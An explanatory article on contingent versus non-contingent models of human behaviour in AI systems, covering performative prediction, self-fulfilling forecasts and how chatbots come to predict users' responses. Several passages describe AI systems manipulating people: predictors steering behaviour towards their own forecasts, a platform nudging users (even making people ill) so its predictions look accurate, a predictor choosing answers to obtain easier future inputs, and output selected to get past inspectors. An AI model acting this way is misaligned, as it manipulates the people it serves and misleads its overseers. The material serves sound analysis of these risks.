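# Contingent and non-contingent models of human behaviour in AI systems: how to tell them apart

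## What makes a model of people contingent on the system's actions

Many AI systems predict what people will do. A driverless car predicts whether the driver of the van behind it will brake, and an online shop's software estimates who is about to buy. A *contingent* model of human behaviour makes predictions that depend on what the system itself does. A *non-contingent* model predicts people's behaviour as though the system's actions had no effect on it.

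Whether a model of people is contingent on the system's actions affects how far an AI system could steer the people it deals with. If a chatbot's network contains predictions of how a voter would react to each of several possible answers, the chatbot could choose its answer to get a particular reaction. It could not do this with only a general expectation about what voters do, though its answers might still sway the voter. These cases are hard to tell apart partly because people use the words "model", "action" and "depends" loosely.

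### Models, actions and policies

A human model is any part of an AI system that predicts what people will do, say or believe. It can be a separate piece of software or a pattern in a neural network that nobody designed for the purpose. Driving researchers use the term about this broadly. *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) reviews 200 models and counts as a driver model any collection of assumptions, "not necessarily explicit", about how drivers observe the road, update their intentions and act. By that definition, a cruise control that assumes the car ahead will hold its speed has a crude human model. *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making* (2024), a review of planning systems that work with people, likewise counts a method as "human-aware" even if it has no explicit model of human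 behaviour.

The AI safety debate uses the phrase slightly differently. *Thoughts on Human Models* applies it mainly to models of what people value or approve of. A program that predicts whether people would say yes to a design fits both uses, because saying yes is both behaviour and a sign of approval. *Thoughts on Human Models* also warns that a system can learn a human model without anyone intending it to. For example, a system that designs a city's mass transit can hardly avoid learning something about passengers.

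An action is anything the system does that could reach people, such as a statement, a move in a game, an order on an exchange or a published forecast. A calculation that never leaves the machine is not an action. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which applies control engineering to generative AI, treats a chatbot's next word or sentence as an action. It models the next state of the world as a function of the current state, the AI's action and the human's action.

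A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions based on what it has observed. A policy need not involve a model of human behaviour. For example, a shop's policy could be to flip a coin to decide who gets a discount.

### The two kinds of model in symbols

Write *h* for the human behaviour in question, *x* for what the system has observed and *a* for an action. A non-contingent model gives

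P(h | x),

the probability of the behaviour given the observations. A contingent model gives

P(h | x, do(a)),

the probability of the behaviour if the system, having observed *x*, sets its action to *a*. For the model to count as contingent, this probability has to differ between at least two of the actions open to the system. An input marked "action" is not enough, because a network can accept such an input and return nearly the same answer whatever goes in. The same system can also be contingent about one behaviour and not about another.

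Take a shop whose program predicts whether a visitor will buy an umbrella. Visitors who get no offer buy with probability 0.30, and visitors who get a discount buy with probability 0.45. In the past the shop drew lots and gave 40% of visitors the discount. Of every 1,000 visitors, then, 400 had a discount and 180 of them bought; 600 had none, and 180 of those bought too. That makes 360 sales, so a non-contingent model predicts

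0.40 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.36

for the next visitor, whatever the shop does next. This is a marginal prediction: it does not take the system's next action as an input, and so it averages over the actions in the training data. The contingent model gives two action-conditioned predictions, 0.45 and 0.30, and therefore their difference, 0.15.

The marginal prediction in the example, a purchase rate of 0.36, is correct for visitors as a group as long as the lottery continues, because it depends on how often the shop gave discounts under that policy. No individual visitor buys at that rate. If the shop starts giving everyone the discount, the rate rises to 0.45 and the prediction is 0.09 too low. If the shop stops offering discounts, the rate falls to 0.30 and the prediction is 0.06 too high.

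The two models can lead the program to different choices. Suppose the shop earns 10 on an umbrella at full price and 8 at the discount. The contingent model puts expected earnings per visitor at 0.30 × 10 = 3.00 without the offer and 0.45 × 8 = 3.60 with it, so it favours the discount. A program that uses 0.36 in both cases gets 3.60 without the offer and 2.88 with it, so it drops the discount. It would drop any discount, however effective, because it predicts the same purchase rate at any price.

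The non-contingent model is still useful. If the lottery continues and the shop only wants to know how many umbrellas to stock, 0.36 is the number it needs. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) explains when prediction alone is enough by comparing a policymaker who sees clouds and wonders whether to carry an umbrella with another who faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. Carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain, so a forecast is enough to decide. The rain dance is worth paying for only if it causes rain. The paper splits an action's effect on the payoff into a direct part, which depends on how much rain there will be, and a part that runs through the action's effect on the rain. The shop's discount has both parts. The shop gives up 2 on each sale it would have made anyway (0.30 × 2 = 0.60 per visitor) and gains extra sales worth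 0.15 × 8 = 1.20, for a net gain of 0.60. It can't work out the 1.20 from a non-contingent model.

Psychologists who study how people judge causes compute the same difference. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, call it Δp, the probability of an outcome when the supposed cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent. *Context and Time in Causal Learning* explains that Δp runs from +1, where the outcome follows the action perfectly, to −1, where the action prevents the outcome. The umbrella discount has a Δp of 0.15.

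### Why the notation has a "do" in it

Because the discounts in the example were assigned by lot, the visitors who got one were no keener on umbrellas to begin with than those who did not. If a clerk had instead handed out the discounts, mostly on wet days, a discount in the records would be a sign of rain, and people buy umbrellas in the rain. When the program itself decides to give a discount on a dry afternoon, that discount is not a sign of rain. The "do" marks an action that the system sets rather than one it finds in the records. Statisticians speak of confounding when a common cause, such as the weather, makes purchases differ between recorded discounts and discounts the system sets.

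Systems that learn by continuing sequences have this problem with their own output. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega and colleagues (2021) showed that a sequence model draws false conclusions, which they call delusions, about hidden circumstances when it treats an action it has just generated as another observation. The model avoids this if it treats its own actions as interventions, so that an action is evidence about what comes after it but not about what came before. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) presents this result as the explanation for the common complaint that sequence models don't understand the effects of their actions. The problem disappears when the model observes everything relevant. If the weather is already part of *x*, a discount adds no information about it, and the model makes the same prediction whether it observes the discount or sets it.

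### Past actions and candidate actions

A model can take account of what the system has done and still be non-contingent. Suppose the umbrella program records which visitors had a discount last week, and its data show that they buy less this week. Its predictions now depend on the shop's actions, but only on past ones, which the shop can no longer change. These belong to *x*, along with the weather and the time of day. An offer to the visitor at the door is a candidate action, which is one the system could take next but has not yet taken. Only predictions that vary with candidate actions let a system compare how people would respond to the things it might do.

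Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, describe the predictors then popular in driverless-car research as "passive". These predict where other vehicles will go from the recent movements of all the vehicles in the scene, without taking the driverless car's planned action as an input. They must therefore average over everything it might do, or leave interaction out. The team added a second input called a query, which is a complete future path for one car. The query makes it possible to answer questions of the form "if I take action X, what will agent B do?"

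In training, the network received the path that the chosen car really took in 95% of samples and a blank query in the other 5%, so it learned to predict both with and without the query. On more than 8 million pairs of vehicles, the query cut the average error in predicted position from 3.49 to 3.14, about 10%. A variant that received the query only at a late stage of the network had an error of 3.47, so it made almost no use of the action it was given.

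Even the good variant takes its training paths from logs of real driving, so it learned how others behaved when a car in those logs changed lanes. They may behave differently when the system makes the car change lanes.

The same team offers a measure of how contingent a prediction is. For each action, take the gap between the action-conditioned prediction and the marginal one (they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another), then average over the actions:

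I = Σₐ P(a | x) Σₕ P(h | x, a) log [ P(h | x, a) / P(h | x) ].

The result is the mutual information between action and behaviour. It is zero exactly when the prediction is the same for every action that has some chance of occurring. For the umbrella shop, it is about 0.012 in natural-log units, against a total uncertainty of about 0.65 over whether a visitor will buy. Whether a visitor got the discount therefore accounts for less than 2% of that uncertainty, but its effect on buying still determines which offer makes more money, so a small score is not a good reason to ignore the dependence.

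In models that predict text, the same input can hold both past and candidate actions. A conversation transcript contains the chatbot's earlier replies, which are past actions. Someone can also append a reply the chatbot has not yet given, as a candidate action, and have the model predict the user's next message. The network may support such a query even if the finished chatbot never makes it.

### The world and the model can disagree

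Whether people's behaviour depends on what the system does is a separate question from whether the model represents such a dependence. A model may leave out a dependence that exists, or include one that does not.

| | The model represents a dependence | The model represents none |
|---|---|---|
| **People's behaviour depends on the system's actions** | A driverless car's predictor takes the car's planned lane change as an input and predicts that the van behind will slow down | A school's program scores pupils by their risk of dropping out, with no input for what teachers will do once they see the score |
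| **People's behaviour does not depend on them** | A clinic's program predicts that reminder texts raise attendance, when patients turn up equally often without them | A program forecasts tomorrow's passenger numbers for a repair depot that shows the forecast to no one else |

The school program is typical of a very large group of systems. Jessica (2025), in *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems*, quotes a paper she wrote with Liu, Raji, Zhou and others about automated decision systems. They object that designers build these systems to find patterns in one sample and apply them to similar people, but the systems, once in use, change how decision-makers act and so change what happens to the people being scored. Someone who examines only the model in such a system will find that it doesn't depend on the system's actions, and could wrongly conclude that the system has no effect.

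The clinic's program has the opposite fault, a contingent model of an influence that does not exist. Suppose 80% of patients attend whether or not they get a text, so Δp is zero. In a sample of ten patients with texts and ten without, nine of the first group and seven of the second could plausibly attend by chance. A program fitted to those twenty cases predicts a 0.9 probability of attendance with a text and 0.7 without. Its model is contingent by definition because its predictions vary with its actions, but it will send texts that don't affect attendance. People make a similar mistake. Matute and colleagues review experiments in which volunteers see patients recover just as often without a drug as with it and still credit the drug, especially when recovery is common. When the supposed cause is the volunteer's own behaviour, psychologists call the error an illusion of control.

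A system has to experiment to find out which row of the table applies. In *An Infomax Controller for Real Time Detection of Social Contingency*, Movellan worked out how a robot with one sound sensor and one noisemaker could discover whether a responsive person is nearby. The robot's model compares the rate of sounds shortly after the robot makes a noise with the rate at other times. If nobody is responding, the two rates are equal. The robot therefore learns nothing about whether anyone is responding until it has both made a noise and kept silent at least once. In a simulation that began with a 1% belief that anyone was there, the belief passed 50% after about thirty seconds, at the fourth response. Similarly, a shop that had always given the discount could not tell what the discount did, even with plenty of sales data.

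### Having the model, using it, and influencing people without one

A system can contain a contingent model without using it to choose its actions. The umbrella program could print 0.30 and 0.45 in a monthly report while the shop kept drawing lots. Tolstaya and colleagues similarly used their predictions to search old driving logs for risky encounters and to rank which vehicles deserved closer attention when computing time was short. Neither use involves choosing the car's next manoeuvre based on the response it would get.

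Compton and Nagendran (2026), in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, describe how a chatbot could use such a model to choose its replies. They want chatbots to give people more honest feedback on how they treat others. In one design, a language model drafts several replies, and a second, "social consequence" model predicts how the person would react to each, for example by feeling understood or becoming defensive. The system then sends the reply with the best expected effect. They have not built it, and they say that it would need training data on how conversations turned out. The same design would work for selling as well as for counselling.

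A system can influence people without having a model of them. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants saw what looked like an AI's predictions of their own choices, but the systems behind them predicted nothing. The supposed predictions still changed participants' behaviour, and the effect was detectable even after participants had repeatedly seen the predictions fail to match their choices. Predictions attributed to a human expert had an even stronger effect. A change in people's behaviour is therefore weak evidence about whether a system models them.

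Output can also become well fitted to human blind spots through a slower process. *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that when developers inspect a system's output, reject what looks wrong and try again with a new version, the process as a whole favours output that gets past the inspectors, even if no version contains a model of them. The essay considers this pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that does model people.

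### Other names for the same contrast

Nobody appears to be recognised as the first to classify models of people as "contingent" or "non-contingent". The words are descriptive labels, and several fields have their own terms for much the same contrast.

| Field | Non-contingent | Contingent |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics and driving | Passive or marginal prediction | Conditional prediction |
| Trading | Price taker | Trader whose orders move the price |
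| Policy economics | Prediction problem (the umbrella) | Causal problem (the rain dance) |
| Causal statistics | P(h \| x) | P(h \| x, do(a)) |

The matches are close but not exact. Conditional prediction in driving usually means conditioning on recorded actions, without the "do" operator. "Price taker" describes an assumption that is often correct. Someone who buys ten shares of a large company can safely ignore the effect on the price, but a fund that sells a tenth of the company cannot.

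An older use of the word "contingent", in psychology and robotics, describes behaviour rather than models. In *Vision-based Contingency Detection*, Lee, Kiser and colleagues call a person's response contingent if the person changes what they are doing within a set time of a robot's signal. Their detector recognised such responses with 79% accuracy. In studies of infants, a contingent mobile moves when the baby kicks; for the non-contingent group, as *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (2025) describes, the experimenters replay the movements that another baby produced. Compton and Nagendran call an AI contingent if its replies depend on how the user behaves. This is the reverse of the dependence in a contingent model of people, where the person's behaviour depends on what the system does. A chatbot that flatters every user alike is non-contingent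 in Compton and Nagendran's sense, whether or not its network contains a contingent model of those users.

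## Fixing which action, which people and what period are in question

A human model can be contingent on one of a system's actions but not another, or for some people but not others. Deciding whether it is contingent therefore requires first fixing the action, the people, the behaviour and the period.

Take an app that teaches languages. Its program can e-mail learners a progress report every Sunday, and it predicts what they will do.

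| Action | People | Behaviour | Period | Prediction with the action | Prediction without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the Sunday e-mails | Learners who accept e-mail | Open the app | Minute after the first e-mail | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Send the Sunday e-mails | Learners who accept e-mail | Open the app | Month after the first e-mail | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Send the Sunday e-mails | Learners who block e-mail | Open the app | Month after the first e-mail | 0.40 | 0.40 |
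| Send the Sunday e-mails | Learners who accept e-mail | Get the next exercise wrong | Next session | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Offer an easier exercise | Learners who accept e-mail | Get the next exercise wrong | Next session | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The first two rows differ only in the period. The model is non-contingent over a minute, because hardly anyone reads an e-mail that fast, but contingent over a month, with a difference of 0.15. An auditor who checked only the first minute would correctly find no dependence in that period.

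A longer period can hide an effect that a shorter one shows. Suppose a phone notification doubles the number of learners who open the app within the hour, but all of them would have opened it later that week anyway. A prediction of whether they open the app within the hour then depends on the notification, but a prediction for the month does not. The right period depends on which effect is of concern. An hour may be enough to study an impulse purchase, while a change in someone's political views could take months to show.

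The program also acts more than once in a month. If it is going to send the other Sunday e-mails regardless, dropping one might change the monthly prediction by only 0.01. The 0.15 in the table is the difference between two policies, e-mailing every week and never e-mailing. For long periods, the a in do(a) should therefore usually be a policy.

"The people" can mean each person or the total, and the right kind of model can depend on which is meant. Suppose the e-mails bring back 15 in every 100 lapsed learners and annoy 15 in every 100 keen ones into leaving. If the two groups are the same size, the total number of learners does not change. A correct model of the total is then non-contingent, even though a correct model of each learner is contingent.

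### Listing the routes from an output to a person

People usually settle on the wrong action because they look only at what the system shows its users. A safer procedure is to write down everything that leaves the machine, including scores, logs and reports, and follow each item. Who or what receives it? What does the receiver do differently, whom does that affect, and how soon? The trail ends at a person whose behaviour the model predicts, or at a point where nobody uses the output. The common routes are these:

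- The person receives the output directly, as with a chatbot's reply or a price.
- An operator reads the output and acts on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a bank that estimates how likely each loan applicant is to default. An applicant with a high score gets a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely.
- Another program acts on the output. The bank's pricing software might read the score with no employee in between.
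- People change what the system observes about them. Perdomo and colleagues also simulate applicants who adjust things such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score.
- One person's response affects other people. Drivers who switch to a road because an app forecasts light traffic slow down everyone already on it.
- The output ends up in the training data of a later version. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the research that followed the 2020 paper, call this a data feedback loop. For language models, the worry is that a model trained on earlier models' text loses parts of the original distribution.
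- People read a prediction about themselves and respond to it.

The traffic forecast affects other drivers within minutes, while the bank's score may take years to affect a default. Someone who looked only at what loan applicants see would find no way for the score to affect defaults, because the bank never shows it to them.

The last route is through a published forecast, which counts as an action because it can reach people. This route is the easiest to miss because a forecast looks like a report about the world. A forecast kept sealed until after the event can't reach anyone beforehand, which is why some proposals would reward a system only for predictions nobody reads. The section on catastrophic risk discusses these proposals.

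### Forecasts that people read

Economists worried about this route long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that in 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that correct economic forecasts were impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it was meant to predict. If the forecaster published a new forecast that corrected for people's reaction, people would react to that one too, and so on without end.

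Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in 1954, as did Herbert Simon in a separate paper the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices and Simon about election forecasts. They distinguished a *private* prediction, which has no effect on events, from a *public* one, which may have. Call the public forecast *f* and the outcome that follows its publication R(f). The forecast comes true if

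f = R(f).

Both papers showed that such a forecast exists if the outcome has an upper and a lower limit and R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. A drawing is enough to prove this for a single number between 0 and 1. In a square with forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side, the diagonal marks the points where the two are equal. The curve of R starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. Because R is continuous, the curve has to meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast comes true.

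Take an election with two candidates. With no published forecast, one of them gets 48% of the vote. If a newspaper publishes a forecast *f*, her share becomes

R(f) = 0.42 + 0.2f.

This is a *bandwagon* effect, in which more people vote for her the better she seems to be doing. The numbers are consistent with an electorate that expects her to get 30% when no forecast is published, since 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.48. Suppose the newspaper has an excellent private estimate of 48% and prints it. Her share is then 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.48 = 0.516, so the forecast is 3.6 points too low, and publishing it has turned her predicted loss into a win. A published forecast f is accurate only if f = 0.42 + 0.2f, which gives f = 0.42 / 0.8 = 0.525, or 52.5%.

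The example assumes that polls move voters towards the leader. But some voters switch to the candidate who is behind, which researchers call the *underdog* effect. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies differ on how strong the two effects are. A newspaper therefore couldn't look up the 0.2 in the formula, or even be confident of its sign.

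The theorem's main practical weakness is that forecasters may never find the correct forecast even though it exists. As Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, they must know R to find it, including how far people believe the forecast. Suppose voters in the example move only half as far towards the forecast as the newspaper thinks. The share is then 0.45 + 0.1f, and the forecast that comes true is 50%. If the newspaper assumed full belief, it would print 52.5% and the result would be 50.25%.

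In Palacio-Vera's own model, the difficulty of making a correct public forecast depends on the kind of people involved. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not. If there are many hermits, and people revise their expectations after each error, a correct public forecast is possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe it.

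Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied markets in which people trade under uncertainty. He found that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Reaching the self-consistent forecast by retraining

The theorem proves that a correct forecast exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. One natural method is to publish a forecast, look at the result, correct the forecast and publish again. The philosopher Roger Buck thought the theorem depended on this series of forecasts converging. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that this was "an admittedly tempting mistake". Someone who knows R can solve for the correct forecast and publish once.

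Developers of machine-learning systems seldom know R, so they do use the series: they retrain a model on new data whenever its predictions go wrong. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this succeeds. In their framework, a *performative prediction* is one that changes the outcome it predicts. Let θ stand for the numbers that define a predictive model. Putting the model into use produces a distribution of data, D(θ), which they describe as the result of a do-intervention that sets the model to θ. The action here is the choice of which model to put into use. The *performative risk* is the model's average error on the data that it brings about:

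PR(θ) = E[ loss(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ).

In ordinary machine learning the data come from a fixed distribution, and θ appears only in the loss. Here θ also appears in the distribution, because changing the model changes the data as well as the predictions.

A model θ* is *performatively stable* if no other model has a smaller error on the data that θ* produces:

θ* minimises E[ loss(z; θ) ] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ*).

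Retraining a stable model on its own results gives the same model back. In the election, 52.5% is stable.

Whether retraining gets there depends mostly on how strongly people respond. Perdomo and colleagues call the data ε-*sensitive* if a change in θ moves the distribution by at most ε times the size of the change. (They measure how far a distribution moves by the earth mover's distance, roughly how much probability has to shift and how far.) They also need two properties of the loss. It must curve upwards by at least γ as θ moves away from its best value, and its slope must change by no more than β times any change in θ or in the data. If

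ε < γ / β,

retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ.

For an election share scored by squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, which means that a change in the forecast must move the result by less than the change itself. In the example, ε is 0.2. Suppose the newspaper prints 48% at the first election and the previous result at each later one. The results are 51.6, 52.3 and 52.5. The distance from 52.5 starts at 4.5 points and shrinks to a fifth each time, to 0.9, 0.18 and 0.04. This assumes that voters react the same way at every election. The framework also assumes this, because it requires D(θ) to be the same whenever someone uses the model θ.

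If people respond more strongly, retraining can fail to settle. Suppose underdog voters were so numerous that the share was 1 − f. A forecast of 48% would produce 52%, a forecast of 52% would produce 48%, and the newspaper would alternate between them for ever, although a forecast of 50% would come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a variant of retraining that prevents large jumps between versions. Moving the forecast only halfway from 48% towards the result of 52% would reach 50% in one step. Sometimes no stable point exists. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 without end. The 1954 theorem does not apply there, because the response jumps.

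A strong bandwagon effect can also mean that any of several forecasts would come true if published. Suppose the candidate gets 45% after any forecast up to 48%, 55% after any forecast of 52% or more, and a share that rises steadily in between. Then forecasts of 45%, 50% and 55% would each come true. A newspaper that starts at 49% and retrains ends at 45%, and one that starts at 51% ends at 55%. Both end with perfect forecasts, but the candidate loses in the first case and wins in the second.

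### Accuracy does not show which kind of model a forecaster has

In the original example, the newspaper that printed the previous result reached 52.5% without representing how voters react. Its program could be one line that copies the last result. A second newspaper might know that R(f) = 0.42 + 0.2f, solve R(f) = f and print 52.5% straight away. From then on, the two publish the same forecast and are equally accurate. The only difference is that the second can work out what would happen if it printed another forecast. If it printed 40%, for example, the result would be 50%. The first newspaper's program can't take a hypothetical forecast as input, so its human model is non-contingent, even though the forecast affects the vote.

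Two recent results suggest that such cases are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a learning algorithm converges to performative stability if its *regret*, its total loss beyond that of the best single model in hindsight, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A broad class of ordinary algorithms meets this condition without needing a model of how people respond to predictions.

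In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) shows that when predictions affect outcomes but not the information the forecaster starts from, an algorithm can always find a forecaster whose predictions match what happens, on average and within many specified groups, however abruptly people respond. The algorithm repeatedly publishes predictions and observes the outcomes, then picks at random one of the forecasting rules it used. The outcomes then look as if they were drawn from the forecaster's stated probabilities. Perdomo notes that someone who saw only the data might conclude that the forecaster had no influence on the outcomes.

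Such forecasts can still be useless. Suppose that people act with whatever probability the forecaster announces for them. If it announces 50% for everyone, half of them act, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated but doesn't identify who will act. Its average squared error is 0.25. If it announces 100% for everyone, everyone acts and the error is zero. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can pass every calibration test of this kind and explain none of the variation in outcomes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) found a related problem with retraining, which can converge to the model with the highest performative risk for some strengths of response that satisfy ε < γ/β.

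A good track record therefore leaves the type of model open. It doesn't even show that people ignored the forecasts.

### Predictors that move people towards the prediction

A forecaster can reduce its error by changing the forecast or by changing the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first *learning* and the second *steering*. Retraining involves only learning, because each round treats the latest data as given. The forecasts still change the outcomes, but the procedure doesn't select forecasts for that effect.

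A system that minimises performative risk does take into account how its forecasts change behaviour, and it may not choose the stable forecast. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the probability that a person acts depends partly on the score the model gives that person. If people in one group act with probability 0.5 + 0.2s when their score is s, the stable score is 62.5%, because 62.5% of them then act. The score with the lowest performative risk is 66.7%, although only 63.3% of people then act. This score overstates how many people will act, but it also moves behaviour further from 50–50, which makes it easier to predict. On balance, the average squared error falls slightly, from 0.2344 to 0.2333.

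Forecasters are often scored by rules designed to reward honesty, and these rules work when a forecast doesn't influence the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that when a forecast does influence the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is, under fairly mild assumptions, almost never one that comes true. A forecaster who knew how people would respond, and cared only about the score, would therefore distort the forecast. But distortion doesn't prove that a system has a contingent model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods that deploy slightly altered models and keep the changes that lower the risk. This kind of trial and error finds the distorted forecast without predicting anyone's response.

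*How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) applies the idea to internet platforms that sell predictions about their users. Analysts normally treat the behaviour as fixed and improve the prediction. A platform could instead keep the prediction and push the behaviour towards it, with notifications, recommendations or changes to a feed. In one example, the maker of a stress-reduction app relies on a platform's predictions of mental-health risk. Suppose the platform gives each of 100 users a risk of 0.9, and 60 of them would become ill if left alone. The platform can make the average prediction match the outcome either by lowering the scores to 0.6 or by making another 30 people ill.

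The argument requires a platform that profits from apparent accuracy, can change users' behaviour, and measures its accuracy after doing so. The platform also needs a way to predict which way a given nudge will push a user. That could be a contingent model, or a reinforcement-learning program that has found by trial and error which nudges reduce prediction error. The predictions of behaviour could still come from a non-contingent model. Shmueli and Tafti say they offer no new evidence that platforms behave this way. They do point out a risk to the platform's customers, which is that predictions that were accurate while the platform was pushing people may fail when a customer uses them without the push.

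A system's predictions might also depend on how people would respond to them, even if no company intends this. Byrnes (2019), in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, considers a system trained only to fill in missing parts of documents. He calls its environment *interactive* if its inputs depend on its earlier outputs or internal states. In his example, engineers ask the system to complete a sentence naming a promising material for solar cells, then feed it journal articles about whatever it names. Suppose articles about pyrite are confusing and articles about hematite are clear. A system that looks ahead and picks the most coherent continuation might answer "hematite" partly because that answer would lead the engineers to feed it clear articles.

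A commenter on the essay raised two objections. First, a system with consistent probabilities would not lower the probability of "pyrite" for this reason, because it should assign a very high probability to a confusing article following that word. Second, the usual training method, which adjusts a network slightly after each error, rewards only the accuracy of the current prediction, so it penalises an unlikely first word even if that word would make later ones easier to predict. Training may produce self-fulfilling predictions, but it does not search for the ones that are easiest to get right.

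Byrnes accepted the logic of the first point but replied that a practical system might use rough rules of thumb instead of consistent probabilities, much as people do. His argument therefore applies only to a system that operates in an interactive environment, compares whole continuations, and compares them in a flawed way. He labelled the essay brainstorming and left open whether language models of the usual design behave this way. At the time, their training documents came in a fixed order that their outputs could not affect. Developers now also train language models on multi-step tasks in which each output affects the next input, so interactive environments are no longer unusual.

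*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) studies how people could safely use language models as predictors of the world. It starts by assuming that the predictor does not steer in this way because it is *myopic*, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can and never chooses an early output to make later ones easier. A myopic predictor would not answer "hematite" to get clearer articles, or take over computers to improve its forecasts, unless it was predicting an agent that would. The paper treats myopia as something developers would have to ensure, because training on a prediction task does not by itself determine how a system behaves in unfamiliar situations.

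Myopia does not solve the problem of a single prediction that affects its own outcome. In the election with three self-consistent forecasts, a predictor that ignores the accuracy of its later forecasts could still publish 45%, 50% or 55%, and each would come true. All three are equally accurate, so some incidental feature of the predictor's training or starting point would determine which one it publishes, and therefore who wins.

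## Reading the training data and objective for signs of a contingent model

The next step is to examine the system's training data and objective, because accuracy does not show which kind of human model it has. The data limit what the system could have learned about people's responses, and the objective determines whether that knowledge improved its score. Developers often publish enough about both for an outsider to form a view.

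Take a gym whose program answers members who write in to cancel. The program can offer them a free month. An inspector would ask about its training in this order:

1. What do the data record?
2. Whose actions appear in the data, and did those actions vary between similar people?
3. What does training reward?
4. Over how many steps does the reward count?

The answers to 1 and 2 show whether the program could have learned how members respond to it, and the answers to 3 and 4 show whether training pushed it to learn this. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a score for them, so its own trials are part of the data.

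| Set-up | What a system can learn | What training rewards | What it cannot learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of people the system never dealt with | Who leaves, and how often | Accurate marginal predictions | How members respond to the program |
| Logs made under one fixed policy | What follows the usual action for each kind of member | Accurate predictions under that policy | What would follow a different action |
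| Text in which people answer other people | How people respond to messages | Accurate prediction of the next word | How people respond to this system in particular |
| Reinforcement learning on user ratings | Which replies get high ratings, and from whom | High ratings, however the system gets them | Effects that appear after the rating |
| Reinforcement learning against simulated users over many turns | Which replies lead to good conversations with the simulator | The outcome of the whole conversation | Anything real people do that the simulator does not |

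### Records and logs

Suppose the gym trains its program on payment records from before the program existed. The program can learn that 8% of members leave each January, but not how its own messages affect whether they leave. But if employees used to phone some members and noted the calls in the records, a model could learn from those calls, which are similar to the program's messages. An inspector should check the training data for actions taken by anyone, not just by the system.

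In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that most AI development treats the world as something that does not respond. Developers train a system on a fixed collection of text, then against a frozen scoring program, and measure its progress on fixed tests. But after release, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to what the system does.

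This criticism applies even to a system that correctly predicts the response to each of its actions. Suppose 100 members a month ask to cancel, and 30 of them stay when offered the free month. The program learns this from its records and makes the offer to everyone who asks. Members hear about this, and soon 300 a month ask to cancel, most of them only to get the free month. The program had a contingent model of how a member responds to an offer, but no model of how members would respond to a policy of always making one. Trivedi and colleagues call such a strategy self-undermining, because the more a system exploits a pattern in old data, the more reason people have to change their behaviour.

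Logs of the system's own work can be just as uninformative. If the program has always made the offer, its logs, like those of the shop that always gave a discount, don't show what people do without it. The problem can be harder to notice when a rule decides who gets the offer. Suppose the program offers the free month to everyone who has been a member for over a year and to nobody else, and 70% of the long-standing members stay, compared with 40% of the newer ones. The offer might account for all of the difference or none of it.

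Training on such logs doesn't even favour a model that uses the offer. Because the length of membership determines the offer, a network that uses only the length of membership can predict 70% and 40% as accurately as one that also uses the offer. If the program had broken its rule at random for one member in twenty, the logs would contain similar members with and without the offer, and a network that used the offer could make smaller errors than one that didn't.

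### How a language model becomes contingent

A language model starts with *pretraining*, in which a network learns to predict each next word, or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. Suppose the text includes conversations between gym employees and members who want to cancel, and that one member in ten agrees to stay after a curt answer, while three in ten agree after the offer of a free month. A network that ignored the employee's answer would make the same prediction in both cases and have larger errors. Pretraining therefore favours a network whose prediction of the member's next message depends on what the employee wrote.

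At this stage none of the messages come from the system. The network has learned something like P(h | x, m), where m is a message from anyone.

Developers then turn the network into a chatbot. The network writes the employee's part, and the software adds that message to the transcript and waits for the member to reply. If someone uses the same network to predict that reply, the prediction depends on a message the network wrote. The message m is now the system's action a, so the human model is contingent on the system's own actions. This required no further training, because the network's message took the place of the employee's.

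The predictions can still be wrong. People may respond differently to a machine than to an employee. The employees may also have made offers mainly to members who seemed open to them, a kind of confounding covered in the next section.

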